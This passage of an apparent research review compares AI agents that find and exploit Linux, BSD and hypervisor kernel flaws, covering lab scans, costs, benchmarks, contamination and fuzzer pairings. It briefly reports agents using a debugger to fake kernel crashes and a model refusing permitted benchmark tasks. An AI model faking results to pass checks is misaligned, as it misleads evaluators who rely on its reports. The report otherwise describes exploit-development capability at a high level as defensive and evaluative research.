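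Sources also disagree about which model was used. OpenAI's summary calls it only "our cyber model", and Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes it as unreleased. Fikar calls it GPT-5.6 Cyber, while OpenNET names both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber and links to OpenAI's announcement of a model with that name. GPT-6 Cyber is probably correct, since it rests on a statement by the company.

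A more consequential error is in the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, which says the model "patched" the flaws. OpenAI's summary says the system "generated patches", meaning drafts that Linux maintainers had yet to review.

### What the exploits could do

OpenAI ran its tests on virtual machines with a standard Linux distribution and did not deliberately weaken them, according to Radar Digital. OpenNET reports that the usual kernel protections were on, including those that stop the kernel from running code in a user's memory and those that hide the location of the kernel's code.

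Far fewer exploits worked on a hardened system. Google's kernelCTF contest pays people for breaking into a Linux system that exposes less of the kernel to ordinary users. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the privilege escalation exploits and 25 of the leaks worked there. If OpenAI tried an exploit for each of the 948 flaws, about 2% succeeded.

This suggests that administrators can remove most of the danger from these flaws, including ones nobody has found yet, by switching off parts of the kernel that users don't need. But the agents may have written their exploits for the standard distribution. Some that failed on the hardened system might have worked with more effort, so 2% is better read as a minimum.

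Even 21 successes in one run of about 30 hours is close to kernelCTF's total for the first ten months of 2026. OpenNET counts 26 privilege escalation exploits demonstrated at the contest that year up to early November.

OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, according to Radar Digital. The company withheld the details for safety reasons, so other specialists cannot yet judge how new the techniques are.

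Local flaws like these matter most on systems that many people share, or after an attacker has broken into one program and wants control of the rest. The count leaves out flaws that only let someone crash the machine.

### July and October compared

In July 2026, OpenAI had searched Linux with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Radar Digital reports that the model found and exploited 166 distinct privilege escalation flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run therefore found 5.7 times as many flaws, at 41% of the cost per flaw.

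These two runs are the most comparable of the laboratory scans because the same company searched the same kernel and counted the same kind of flaw, each with a working exploit. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model, under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities".

The October run used a different model, but it also cost 2.4 times as much as the July run. With October's budget and the same cost per flaw, the July run would have found about 390 flaws. The October run still found about 2.4 times that many. In practice, the July run would probably have found fewer than 390, because a search tends to find the easier flaws first.

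The higher cost may also partly result from October's success, since each reproduced flaw leads to further spending on an exploit and a patch. If so, it would be wrong to treat the extra spending as an initial advantage for the newer model.

The kernel had changed too. Developers had spent three more months fixing flaws, which should have made the October search harder, but they had also added code, which brings new flaws. OpenAI may have improved the system around the model as well. It is reasonable to think that the newer model accounts for much of the improvement, but its share can't be measured without running both models several times with the same system, kernel version and budget.

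### Ten days later

After ten days of scanning and analysis, the main Linux code contained fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, developers were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 43% of the total. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI had forwarded hundreds of reports and draft patches, starting with the most critical, so the maintainers had not yet received reports of some of the remaining flaws.

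Maintainers merged 61 fixes in ten days, which is fast, and OpenAI says they are moving quickly. But those fixes cover only 6% of the flaws. How that share compares with other programmes depends largely on the maintainers' workload, which this report discusses later.

The figures also include the independent work of other Linux developers, so other people may have known about some of the flaws before OpenAI reported them. The number of flaws that were new to everyone could therefore be well below 948. The run is still nearly as good a test of the agents' abilities, as long as they did not learn of the flaws from public discussions.

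When a developer outside OpenAI fixes a flaw that the system also reported, the fix in effect confirms the finding. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the full set of 948 findings in this way.

### Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and FreeBSD

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD was much smaller. It took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced the 27-year-old crash flaw and several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues call the crash flaw the most critical they found in OpenBSD.

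Like OpenAI's scouts, the model first sorted the code. It rated how likely each file was to contain an interesting flaw, and the team then assigned agents to different files, starting with the most promising. Assigning different files also reduced duplicates, because agents choosing their own starting points could find the same flaw hundreds of times. A final agent reviewed the reports and removed those that were correct but trivial.

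The average run cost about $20. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 72, the search cost roughly $280 to $560 per finding. Anthropic and OpenAI counted different things, so this range is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $1,280 per flaw. The OpenBSD findings did not need a working exploit to count, and the most serious of them would not have qualified for OpenAI's list because it causes a crash without giving the attacker new privileges. The closest OpenAI figure is $704 per reproduced flaw, which also includes the cost of the later stages.

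OpenBSD is also a smaller system with a long history of careful auditing, so its flaws may be rarer and cost more to find. The search found nothing worse than a crash, which suggests that the audits worked, but a single search on a modest budget can't establish that.

The FreeBSD search is known mainly for finding a 17-year-old overflow that gives a remote attacker complete control. This flaw is more severe than anything found in the OpenBSD search, and more severe than a typical flaw among OpenAI's 948 because the attacker needs no account on the machine. A count of flaws does not measure severity, so a laboratory that found one such flaw might have done more for users than one that found twenty local ones.

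By April 2026 Anthropic had identified thousands of flaws that it considered high or critical in severity across all the software it searched, far more than in the two kernels. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Human contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Anthropic had already sorted those reports by severity, and agreement might have been lower on the rest.

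### OpenAI's June 2026 campaign

In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began a joint campaign to find and fix bugs in open-source software, using models that included GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the first week produced hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 public reports across 19 projects, with many more findings still confidential. These totals combine different kinds of software and findings at different stages of proof, so they can't be compared with the July and October runs to show a trend.

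The campaign is more informative about human labour. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of its engineers and paired them with maintainers. Two dozen engineers working for five days would put in 120 working days, or about one day for each of the 115 changes and reports that the campaign made public that week. This is only a rough estimate, since the engineers also worked on the confidential findings and on tools for later use. Still, it suggests that people did a lot of work that a bill for model use would not include.

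The agents also saved some human labour. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a testing setup that Trail of Bits completed in less than a day with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The company estimates that building it by hand would ordinarily take at least several weeks. The engineers also built a system that looks for variants of publicly known flaws. Agents remove duplicates and likely false alarms from its results, and engineers confirm the strongest candidates by hand.

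### What a finding costs

| Scan | Total cost | What the laboratory counted | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Claude Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, the worst a remote crash | Roughly $280 to $560 |
| Linux, July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | $513,690 | 166 distinct privilege escalations with exploits | About $3,090 |
| Linux, October 2026, OpenAI's cyber model | $1,213,430 | 948 distinct privilege escalations with exploits | About $1,280 |

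Only the two Linux rows are comparable. Between them, the cost of finding an exploitable flaw fell by more than half in three months. An attacker with a similar model would benefit from the same drop.

Some commentators have compared the October cost with what such exploits earn. Amprazis values the 948 flaws at $18.9 million to $66.3 million in reward programmes. Figures of that size come from the prizes at hacking contests. OpenNET reports that Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable exploit, and multiplying this by 948 gives almost exactly Amprazis's range.

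Multiplying contest prizes by 948 exploits is misleading. The prizes are high because such exploits have been scarce, and no contest would keep paying them for that many. They also pay for a person's time, including failed attempts, whereas OpenAI's figure covers only the model. The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that the computing for one such exploit now costs far less than an expert's work at the going rate.

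The cost per fixed flaw would be more relevant to a defender. Dividing October's cost by the 61 flaws with merged fixes gives about $19,900 each. This figure will fall as maintainers merge more patches, and it wrongly counts fixes that others made independently as OpenAI's.

Human review would raise all of these costs. OpenAI's researchers review results before sending them to the Linux maintainers, who review them again. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, 13 hours of expert time per flaw would double the cost of the October run. A simple missing check might take an hour to review, and a subtle race condition might take several days. The API cost also excludes building the system, any trial runs and training the model.

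### How far to trust the totals

OpenAI built the model, ran the scan, judged the results and published them, and it sells access to its models. The figures could still be accurate, since a working exploit is hard to fake and maintainers who receive a bad report are likely to complain in public. But the company chose which run to describe and decided which exploits counted as distinct flaws. To check the result, an outside team would need access to the model and to OpenAI's system, and about $1.2 million.

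An independent specialist with access to only the reports could check the list by drawing 50 of the 948 at random and trying to reproduce each one. If all 50 could be reproduced, it would be unlikely that more than about 6% of the full list was wrong. The 61 merged fixes are a less useful sample because OpenAI sent the most critical flaws first, and maintainers may have fixed the clearest ones soonest.

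The totals are least informative about the flaws that the scan missed. In the code that the scouts chose, the system found about one exploitable flaw for every 3,000 lines. Applying that rate to the entire kernel would give more than 13,000 flaws, which is almost certainly too many, since the scouts picked the code most likely to contain them. The other 93% of the kernel could still contain many flaws, and the only reason to think it doesn't is the scouts' judgement.

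The system must have missed flaws in the chosen code too, and the July run gives an idea of how many a scan can miss. Unless developers added hundreds of exploitable flaws to Linux in three months, most of the 948 found in October were already there when GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 in July. If all of them were, the July run found at most 18% of the exploitable flaws then present. If half of the 948 were new, it found at most 35%. The July total was therefore far below the number of such flaws in Linux, and a stronger model may well show that October's total was too.

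The overlap between the runs would help to estimate October's recall. For example, if 100 of July's flaws were still unfixed in October and the new run found 80 of them, its recall on those flaws would be 80%. Radar Digital's account does not include the overlap, and the estimate would probably be too high anyway, as with any two searches by similar models.

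## Controlled tests on known kernel flaws

Laboratory scans can't show how many flaws the agents missed, so researchers count failures by testing agents on flaws that developers have already found and fixed. They can then give every model the same task and change one condition at a time. But these tests are easier than real bug hunting in one respect, because someone already knows there is a flaw and usually tells the agent something about it.

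### Reproducing a flaw from its fix

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent system called K-REPRO and tested it on 100 Linux flaws from Google's kernelCTF contest, all of which people had already exploited. For each flaw, the agent received the fix (the code change and the developers' description of it) and the last kernel version before the fix. It could read the source code, run programs in a virtual machine and inspect the running kernel with a debugger, but had no internet access. Its task was to write a program that triggered the flaw and crashed the kernel.

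OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws, and GPT-5.1 Codex, set to reason less, reproduced 47. The stronger model averaged 19 minutes and $4.02 per flaw, including those it failed to reproduce, so each flaw it reproduced cost about $7. Pu and colleagues checked its successes by hand to confirm that each crash came from the right flaw. They also found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to tamper with the kernel and fake a crash, and counted these as failures.

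In a second run, the stronger model reproduced 52 flaws, bringing the total reproduced in at least one of the two runs to 63. If every flaw had had the same independent chance of being reproduced in each run, the total would have been about 79. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added only one, and further attempts added none. Most failures were therefore not due to chance, and rerunning the same agent would not have fixed them.

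Pu and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up one at a time.

| Condition | Flaws reproduced by GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Flaws reproduced by GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 56 | 47 |
| Simpler instructions | 50 | 46 |
| No debugger | 55 | 47 |
| No command-line tools for particular parts of the kernel | 46 | 50 |
| No description of the fix | 39 | 36 |

Removing the description was the only change that clearly hurt both models. The stronger model's drop from 56 to 46 without the command-line tools could be due to chance, especially since the other model improved slightly. Agents without these tools read more source code and wrote programs that called the kernel directly.

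The debugger made little difference because agents mostly used it to confirm what they already believed. The stronger model set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at chosen lines, in 29 of its failed runs. The kernel reached at least one breakpoint in every one of those runs, so getting to the right code was rarely the problem. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that had a public account but that no agent reproduced. In eight cases, the agent had misunderstood the cause of the flaw. Three attempts failed because of the test environment, and two because the agent could not get the timing right.

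Linux developers sometimes describe security fixes vaguely. These results suggest that vague descriptions hinder an agent but don't stop it. The stronger model reproduced 39 flaws when given the code changes without any description.

### The comparison with SyzDirect

SyzDirect, a fuzzer that steers its inputs towards the code a fix has changed, was the best earlier tool for this task. It doesn't work on recent kernels, so Pu and colleagues ran K-REPRO on the 100 older flaws that SyzDirect's developers had used. They could rebuild the kernel for 85 of these, and K-REPRO reproduced 57 of the 85 (67%). SyzDirect had reproduced 42 of the 100. Even if all 42 were among the 85, its rate on those would be 49%.

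The difference in speed is much larger. Successful runs took an average of 17 minutes with K-REPRO and 11.7 hours with SyzDirect. SyzDirect also had ten attempts at each flaw, while K-REPRO had one.

These flaws came from syzbot, so they were of kinds that fuzzers can find, which should have favoured SyzDirect. But syzbot publishes programs that trigger the flaws it finds, and the language model may have seen some of those programs in training. The comparison is good evidence that agents are faster, but weaker evidence that they understand these flaws better.

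### Races and memory-lifetime errors

K-REPRO's stronger model reproduced 7 of 24 race conditions (29%) and 49 of 76 other flaws (64%). To reproduce a race, an agent has to work out which two activities conflict and then make them overlap, sometimes within a very short interval. A correct program may still fail on most attempts, so the agent can't easily tell whether a failure is due to timing or a wrong approach.

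Memory-lifetime errors, such as use-after-free, were also harder to reproduce than out-of-bounds errors, in which the kernel accesses memory beyond the end of a block. Many lifetime errors involve races, so Pu and colleagues excluded races when comparing the two kinds. The stronger model reproduced 13 of 15 out-of-bounds errors (87%) and 36 of 60 lifetime errors (60%). An out-of-bounds error usually involves just one size and one limit, whereas to understand a lifetime error, an agent must know when the kernel releases a block and which other parts of the kernel still hold a reference to it, and the relevant code may be in different files.

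A later test, *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026), showed a similar pattern. Agents detected out-of-bounds errors more reliably than flaws that required reasoning about lifetimes or locking. The two tests used different models, flaws and tasks, so the difficulty probably comes from the type of flaw.

Agents do find races in practice, such as the one in Xen. But scan results probably underrepresent them, and a scanned kernel may be safer from overflows than from races.

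### From a crash to control of the kernel

A crash shows that a flaw is real, but most attackers want control of the system. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents can get beyond a crash, using KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks based on 40 known Linux and Windows flaws. In each task, the agent must produce one building block of an attack, such as overwriting a particular piece of kernel memory, and an automatic check tests for that exact result.

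The best combination was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Given only a description of the flaw and its fix, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. It triggered a kernel fault in 21 of the Linux tasks, so in at least seven it reached the flaw but could not turn it into the required effect. When it also received a working proof of the flaw, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks.

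The Windows tasks all required a different effect from the Linux ones, and the agents had no Windows source code to read, so the results don't show that Windows is safer.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) set a harder goal. The test includes 193 Linux flaws. For each one, the agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to gain full control of the kernel. With some standard defences switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and Claude Mythos Preview on 12. No other model succeeded on more than one. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with these defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 8 and Mythos Preview on 3.

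Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernels are harder to exploit than ordinary programs. Many processes use the kernel's memory at once, which makes its layout hard to predict, and a failed attempt often crashes the machine and leaves little information behind. An exploit may also need changes for each version and configuration of the kernel.

Agents also failed some tasks for reasons other than skill. Across the whole test, which also covers ordinary programs and a browser engine, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, often because it classified a flaw as not exploitable early on and stopped.

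### Where an expert still had to help

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used agents to look for new flaws in Linux, Windows drivers, firmware, web applications and XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. The paper recounts their experience rather than a controlled test and gives no success rates for the kernels, but it is unusually specific about where people had to step in.

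The Linux search used Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer and produced about 200 distinct crashes. More than 20 of the bugs had CVE numbers by the time of the paper, and the team was still disclosing the rest. In XNU, the same model found a buffer overflow that any program on the machine could trigger. It had been in macOS since September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. Another XNU flaw, a use-after-free that an attacker could trigger remotely, was more than a decade old (CVE-2026-28982).

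Finding vulnerabilities in Windows drivers took more human work. Bajaj and colleagues found several using Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, but people had to sort through the issues the agents flagged, most of which were false positives.

The clearest case of expert help is CVE-2026-31419, a race condition in the Linux code that combines several network connections into one. It leads to a use-after-free and had been in the kernel for more than four years. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help, but then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences. A human expert found a way around it and corrected the agent when it chose methods that could not work on that system. The agent completed the remaining steps, and the exploit won $10,000 at kernelCTF.

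Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. In other work from 2026, AI needed much less human help. Mythos Preview wrote its FreeBSD exploit alone, and in OpenAI's October scan, 21 privilege escalation exploits worked on kernelCTF's hardened system.

The model probably explains most of this difference. Developers fixed the network flaw in March 2026, so the October paper describes work with a model that was no longer among the strongest by then. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own. In one test on Firefox, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This low success rate is compatible with Opus 4.6's 14 successes in KEX-bench, because each task there covers only one step of an attack.

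Bajaj and colleagues point out that FreeBSD lacks some defences that a hardened Linux kernel has, so the FreeBSD result doesn't refute their conclusion. OpenAI's 21 successes are a better counterexample, although they came from a list of 948 flaws.

That points to a difference in study design. Bajaj's team wanted to exploit one flaw and stepped in when the agent got stuck, whereas a scan can move on from flaws the agent fails to exploit and count the ones that worked. The software around the model can also make a large difference. In KEX-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in another agent program, OpenCode, with the same instructions, tools and working proofs of concept. Separating these causes would require testing a newer model on the same network flaw and the same hardened system, without human help.

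### Reproducing a flaw and discovering one

When an agent reproduces a flaw from its fix, the fix reveals where to look. Xue and colleagues removed most of this help. They took 100 Linux flaws published in June 2026 and had agents examine the code from before each fix, concentrating on the files that the fix would later change. Each run used one of four models and followed one of 37 publicly available sets of written instructions for finding vulnerabilities, for a total of 14,800 runs.

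The agents named the correct function in 24.4% of runs, but correctly identified the function, the faulty statement and the kind of flaw in only 11.1%. These figures are averages over weak and strong combinations, and the four models did not include the most capable ones of the time. Some answers marked wrong may also have been real but unreported flaws, since the test accepted only the known flaw.

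| Test | What the agent received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-REPRO | The fix and its description | A kernel crash caused by the flaw | 56 of 100 for the better model |
| KEX-bench, Linux | A description and the fix | One specified effect on the kernel | 14 of 25 for the best combination |
| ExploitGym, Linux | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | Full control of the kernel | 22 of 193 for the best model, some defences off |
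| Xue and colleagues | The files containing the flaw | The correct function, statement and kind of flaw | 11.1% of all runs |

The 56% and 11% results came from different models and different flaws, so the difference between them does not measure the value of knowing the fix. A better test would run one agent on the same flaws, giving it the fix in one run, only the relevant files in another, and the whole kernel in a third. Heelan did something similar on a small scale. When he gave o3 more code to search, its hit rate fell sharply.

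Tests on known flaws can also lead agents to other flaws. Heelan was testing o3 on a known flaw when it reported a new one. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 broke into its target 210 times but used the intended flaw in only 120 of those cases. Sometimes agents noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and sometimes they searched for one after giving up on the original. The targets were old versions of software, so the models may have already known about some of these other flaws rather than discovered them.

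### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model saw the answers in training. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an AI vulnerability scanner, warns that a high score on public flaws may reflect memory rather than reasoning. Tests that use kernel flaws from contests are particularly at risk because the finders often publish detailed explanations and working exploits.

Pu and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing flaws fixed before and after the training data of K-REPRO's stronger model ended. The model reproduced 59% of the 58 earlier flaws and 52% of the 42 later ones. The gap could be due to chance, but with so few flaws, the data are also compatible with an advantage of up to about 26 percentage points for the earlier flaws. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since it reproduced 22 flaws that were too recent for it to have seen.

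*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) also found no measurable advantage from contamination, using code from 417 Linux flaws. It tested smaller models, without tools, on classifying code as vulnerable or not. The best scored 52.1%, when guessing would give 50%. Models that perform this badly on every flaw can't show much of an advantage on familiar ones, so the finding is weak evidence about stronger agents.

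A test of browser flaws gives more reason for concern. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. On flaws from June to August 2026, it scored 39%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 5.5% on the June to August flaws.

Contamination may explain much of this drop, but the new flaws may simply have been harder. Xue and colleagues' results show how much the choice of flaws can matter. Their 37 sets of instructions averaged 11.1% on the first set of flaws, but the five best averaged only 6% on a second set of 100 Linux flaws. Memory probably doesn't explain the higher scores on the first set, because its flaws were so recent that the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

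A benchmark that mixes flaws from before and after a model's training can therefore measure contamination only if the two groups are equally difficult and large enough to reveal a moderate difference. KEX-bench includes only three flaws from after the models' training, and Jang and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from them.

### How quickly scores date

Only one team solved the Linux kernel challenge in the semi-final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and the 2025 final included no kernel challenges. By February 2026, K-REPRO had reproduced more than half of the Linux flaws it was tested on, for a few dollars each.

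Scores on ExploitGym have risen just as quickly. In May 2026, the best model solved 17% of the full task set, which includes tasks outside the kernel. In September, OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The time limits may have differed, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for the kernel. Still, the best models can probably now solve many more Linux tasks than the 22 solved in May.

KEX-bench came out in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, but the newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5.4. Its scores are useful for comparing conditions, such as with and without a working proof, but the age of the models makes them much less useful for judging the limit of what agents can do.

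Tests also stop being useful for comparing models when the models get too good at them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar on many early benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum. Newer tests, including ExploitGym, revealed a large gap between them. This matters to government evaluators, who, according to Lbath and colleagues, use sets of tasks to track the leading models and to see how quickly open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) catch up.

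The security company Irregular keeps its FrontierCyber test hard by using real systems with no planted flaw and no prepared answer, covering many kinds of software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

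## Agents paired with fuzzers

Agents and fuzzers have different weaknesses, so many researchers combine them. A fuzzer can run thousands of inputs a minute, but it doesn't account for what the code is meant to do. An agent can work out which part of the kernel to exercise and how, but each attempt is slow, and the agent often guesses wrong about the exact values that trigger a flaw.

### How a fuzzer searches a kernel

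A coverage-guided fuzzer records which code each input reaches. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes new inputs by altering it slightly. Repeating this takes the search gradually deeper into the program. A memory checker usually runs alongside and reports an error as soon as the program touches memory it shouldn't.

Coverage-guided fuzzing works well for a program that reads a single file, such as an image viewer. A kernel's input, however, is a sequence of system calls, the requests that programs make to it, and later calls depend on earlier ones. For example, a program has to open a device before configuring it. Objects created by one call also persist, so some code misbehaves only after a particular sequence has put the kernel into a rare state. Coverage is a poor guide to such states because a fuzzer can run the faulty line many times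 without setting up the conditions in which it fails.

Syzkaller, Google's open-source tool, is the standard fuzzer for Linux, and developers have adapted it to other kernels, including those of FreeBSD and Windows, according to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025). It relies on descriptions of system calls, which specify what each call accepts and which results it needs from earlier calls. People have written most of these descriptions by hand, and Syzkaller rarely gets far into code that lacks them.

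Syzbot runs Syzkaller continuously on the main Linux code and on changes queued for the next version. It tries to attach a program that reproduces each crash, but often can't. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. Among race conditions and similar bugs, 44.7% had no reproducer, compared with 22.4% of the rest.

### Fuzzing hypervisors

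A guest communicates with its hypervisor mainly through emulated devices, and also through direct requests called hypercalls. Emamdoost (2026) points out in *Hardening QEMU with Self-Correcting Fuzzing Pipelines* that QEMU alone emulates more than 200 devices. Devices also have states, so the order of inputs can matter. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) describes a hypervisor fuzzer that generates inputs at random and may try to read a resource before opening it.

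Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own hypervisor, is harder still to fuzz because the input is an entire virtual machine. Its processor state takes up several kilobytes, and many of the fields constrain one another, so the hypervisor immediately rejects almost any random state. *NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2026) avoids this by generating states close to the boundary between valid and invalid. It covered 84.7% of KVM's nested virtualization code on Intel processors, 1.4 times Syzkaller's coverage, and 74.2% on AMD, 11 times Syzkaller's. It found six new vulnerabilities in KVM, Xen and VirtualBox. Developers confirmed all six and have fixed four.

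NecoFuzz uses no language model. It is guided by a checker of valid processor states, which the researchers built from an existing emulator's code and corrected against real processors. A new hypervisor flaw is therefore not in itself evidence that the fuzzer that found it needed AI. Adding a model might still help by supplying this kind of knowledge for many more interfaces than specialists have time to study.

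### Writing the descriptions of valid inputs

Yang, Zhao and Zhang's *KernelGPT* (2024), the first influential pairing for kernels, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write Syzkaller's descriptions. The system gave the model the code that handles a driver's calls, then fetched any other functions the model requested to complete the description. Syzkaller's tools checked the result, and the model corrected any errors they reported.

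Drivers and network sockets make up more than two thirds of the kernel's code. Yang and colleagues examined 359 driver and socket interfaces and found that 141 lacked some or all of their descriptions. KernelGPT produced valid descriptions for 127 of these, compared with 20 for SyzDescribe, an earlier tool that uses fixed rules and can't handle sockets. Using the model cost $34.

In 24-hour runs, the new descriptions increased Syzkaller's coverage by only 2.3%, but they exposed 24 new bugs that Syzkaller could not have found with its existing descriptions. Developers confirmed 21 and had fixed 12 when the paper appeared, and 11 received CVE numbers. The newly covered code probably contained so many bugs because nobody had fuzzed it properly before. Descriptions added later may expose fewer.

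This division of labour also tolerates the model's mistakes. If the model describes a call wrongly, the fuzzer wastes time or misses some code, but any crash it finds is still real.

### Writing the test program

An agent can also write the program that triggers a suspected flaw without a fuzzer. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 100 recent warnings from Sashiko, a Google system that reviews proposed kernel changes and describes possible bugs in words. The paper's system, ReproCue, uses one agent to write the program and another to prepare a suitable kernel and virtual machine. Both follow a map of the usual steps for reproducing bugs in the affected part of the kernel, which ReproCue derived from older bugs it had successfully reproduced.

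ReproCue demonstrated the suspected flaw in 49 of the 100 cases, taking an average of 73 minutes and $0.21 per case. Without its maps, it succeeded in only 14. SyzDirect, the fuzzer that targets chosen code, succeeded in 9 with 24 hours for each case. K-REPRO, which Wu and colleagues had to rebuild from its published description, succeeded in 10. The original K-REPRO reproduced 56 of 100 known flaws, but the rebuilt version used a cheaper model and had no fix to work from. It also ran in a standard environment, while 61 of the warnings needed a different one.

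Wu and colleagues sent all 49 programs to the kernel developers, who replied about 35 and confirmed 34. The researchers report this as a confirmation rate of 69.4%, compared with 9.3% for Sashiko's written warnings. The comparison overstates ReproCue's advantage because its failures never reached the developers. Across all 100 warnings, ReproCue's rate is 34%, still more than three times Sashiko's.

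The 51 other warnings may include many real flaws. ReproCue triggered 64 of 100 known bugs, so its failure to trigger a bug is only weak evidence that the bug doesn't exist.

### Steering the fuzzer towards chosen code

*SyzHarness* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model with the fuzzer Syzkaller to reproduce a known kernel flaw from its fix. The model writes the steps that should bring the kernel into the vulnerable state and leaves uncertain values open for Syzkaller to search. If the search fails, the model receives feedback on how close the runs came to the target code and revises the steps, up to five attempts in all.

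SyzHarness reproduced 78 of 100 kernelCTF flaws. Successful reproductions took a median of 1.2 hours, and model use cost about $2 per case. On the 100 older flaws that SyzDirect's developers had used, SyzHarness reproduced 73 and SyzDirect reproduced 25 under the same conditions. Each system had one attempt per flaw, whereas SyzDirect's published figure of 42 was based on ten.

Telling the model how close it came to reproducing a flaw made the search faster but hardly changed how many flaws were reproduced. On a sample of 60 flaws, SyzHarness reproduced 47 with this feedback and 46 without it.

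### Running the fuzzer and sorting its crashes

CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency response team, lets a model control the fuzzing process itself but keeps the model within fixed limits. The team credits these limits for the system's reliability. Its pilot campaigns found vulnerabilities in VirtualBox and in ModSecurity, a web firewall.

Models can also sort the crashes when there are too many for people to check. This is difficult because a crash's label can be misleading. About a quarter of the syzbot bugs that Bai and colleagues studied appeared only as warnings or hangs, but the fixes for 10.8% of those changed code that protects memory. Bai and colleagues find strong evidence that models can classify bugs, for instance by severity, but much weaker evidence that they can identify a bug's underlying cause.

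### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the largest public test of systems that combine models with fuzzers. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, finding and fixing flaws in C and Java projects. Of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports gave 77% and 61% because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

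At the 2024 semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws. That figure is only roughly comparable with the final's, because the challenges differed and the finalists had more freedom in how they ran their systems.

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C, CyberScoop reported. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

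DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, not per flaw. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any successful submission, including a patch or a correct verdict on a bug report, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models. That total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, including the cost of patching.

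None of the scored results in the final concern kernels, hypervisors, firmware or compilers, so the final is useful here mainly as evidence about the method. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the projects, which include curl, the network analyser Wireshark and several libraries for reading documents. The organisers had prepared a challenge based on the kernel of FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, but excluded it from scoring because it lacked the code needed to connect it to a fuzzer.

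Five of the seven teams gave their fuzzers the model's inputs, including failed ones, in the hope that small changes to an input that had nearly worked would cause a crash. Three teams also gave the fuzzers' results to the model.

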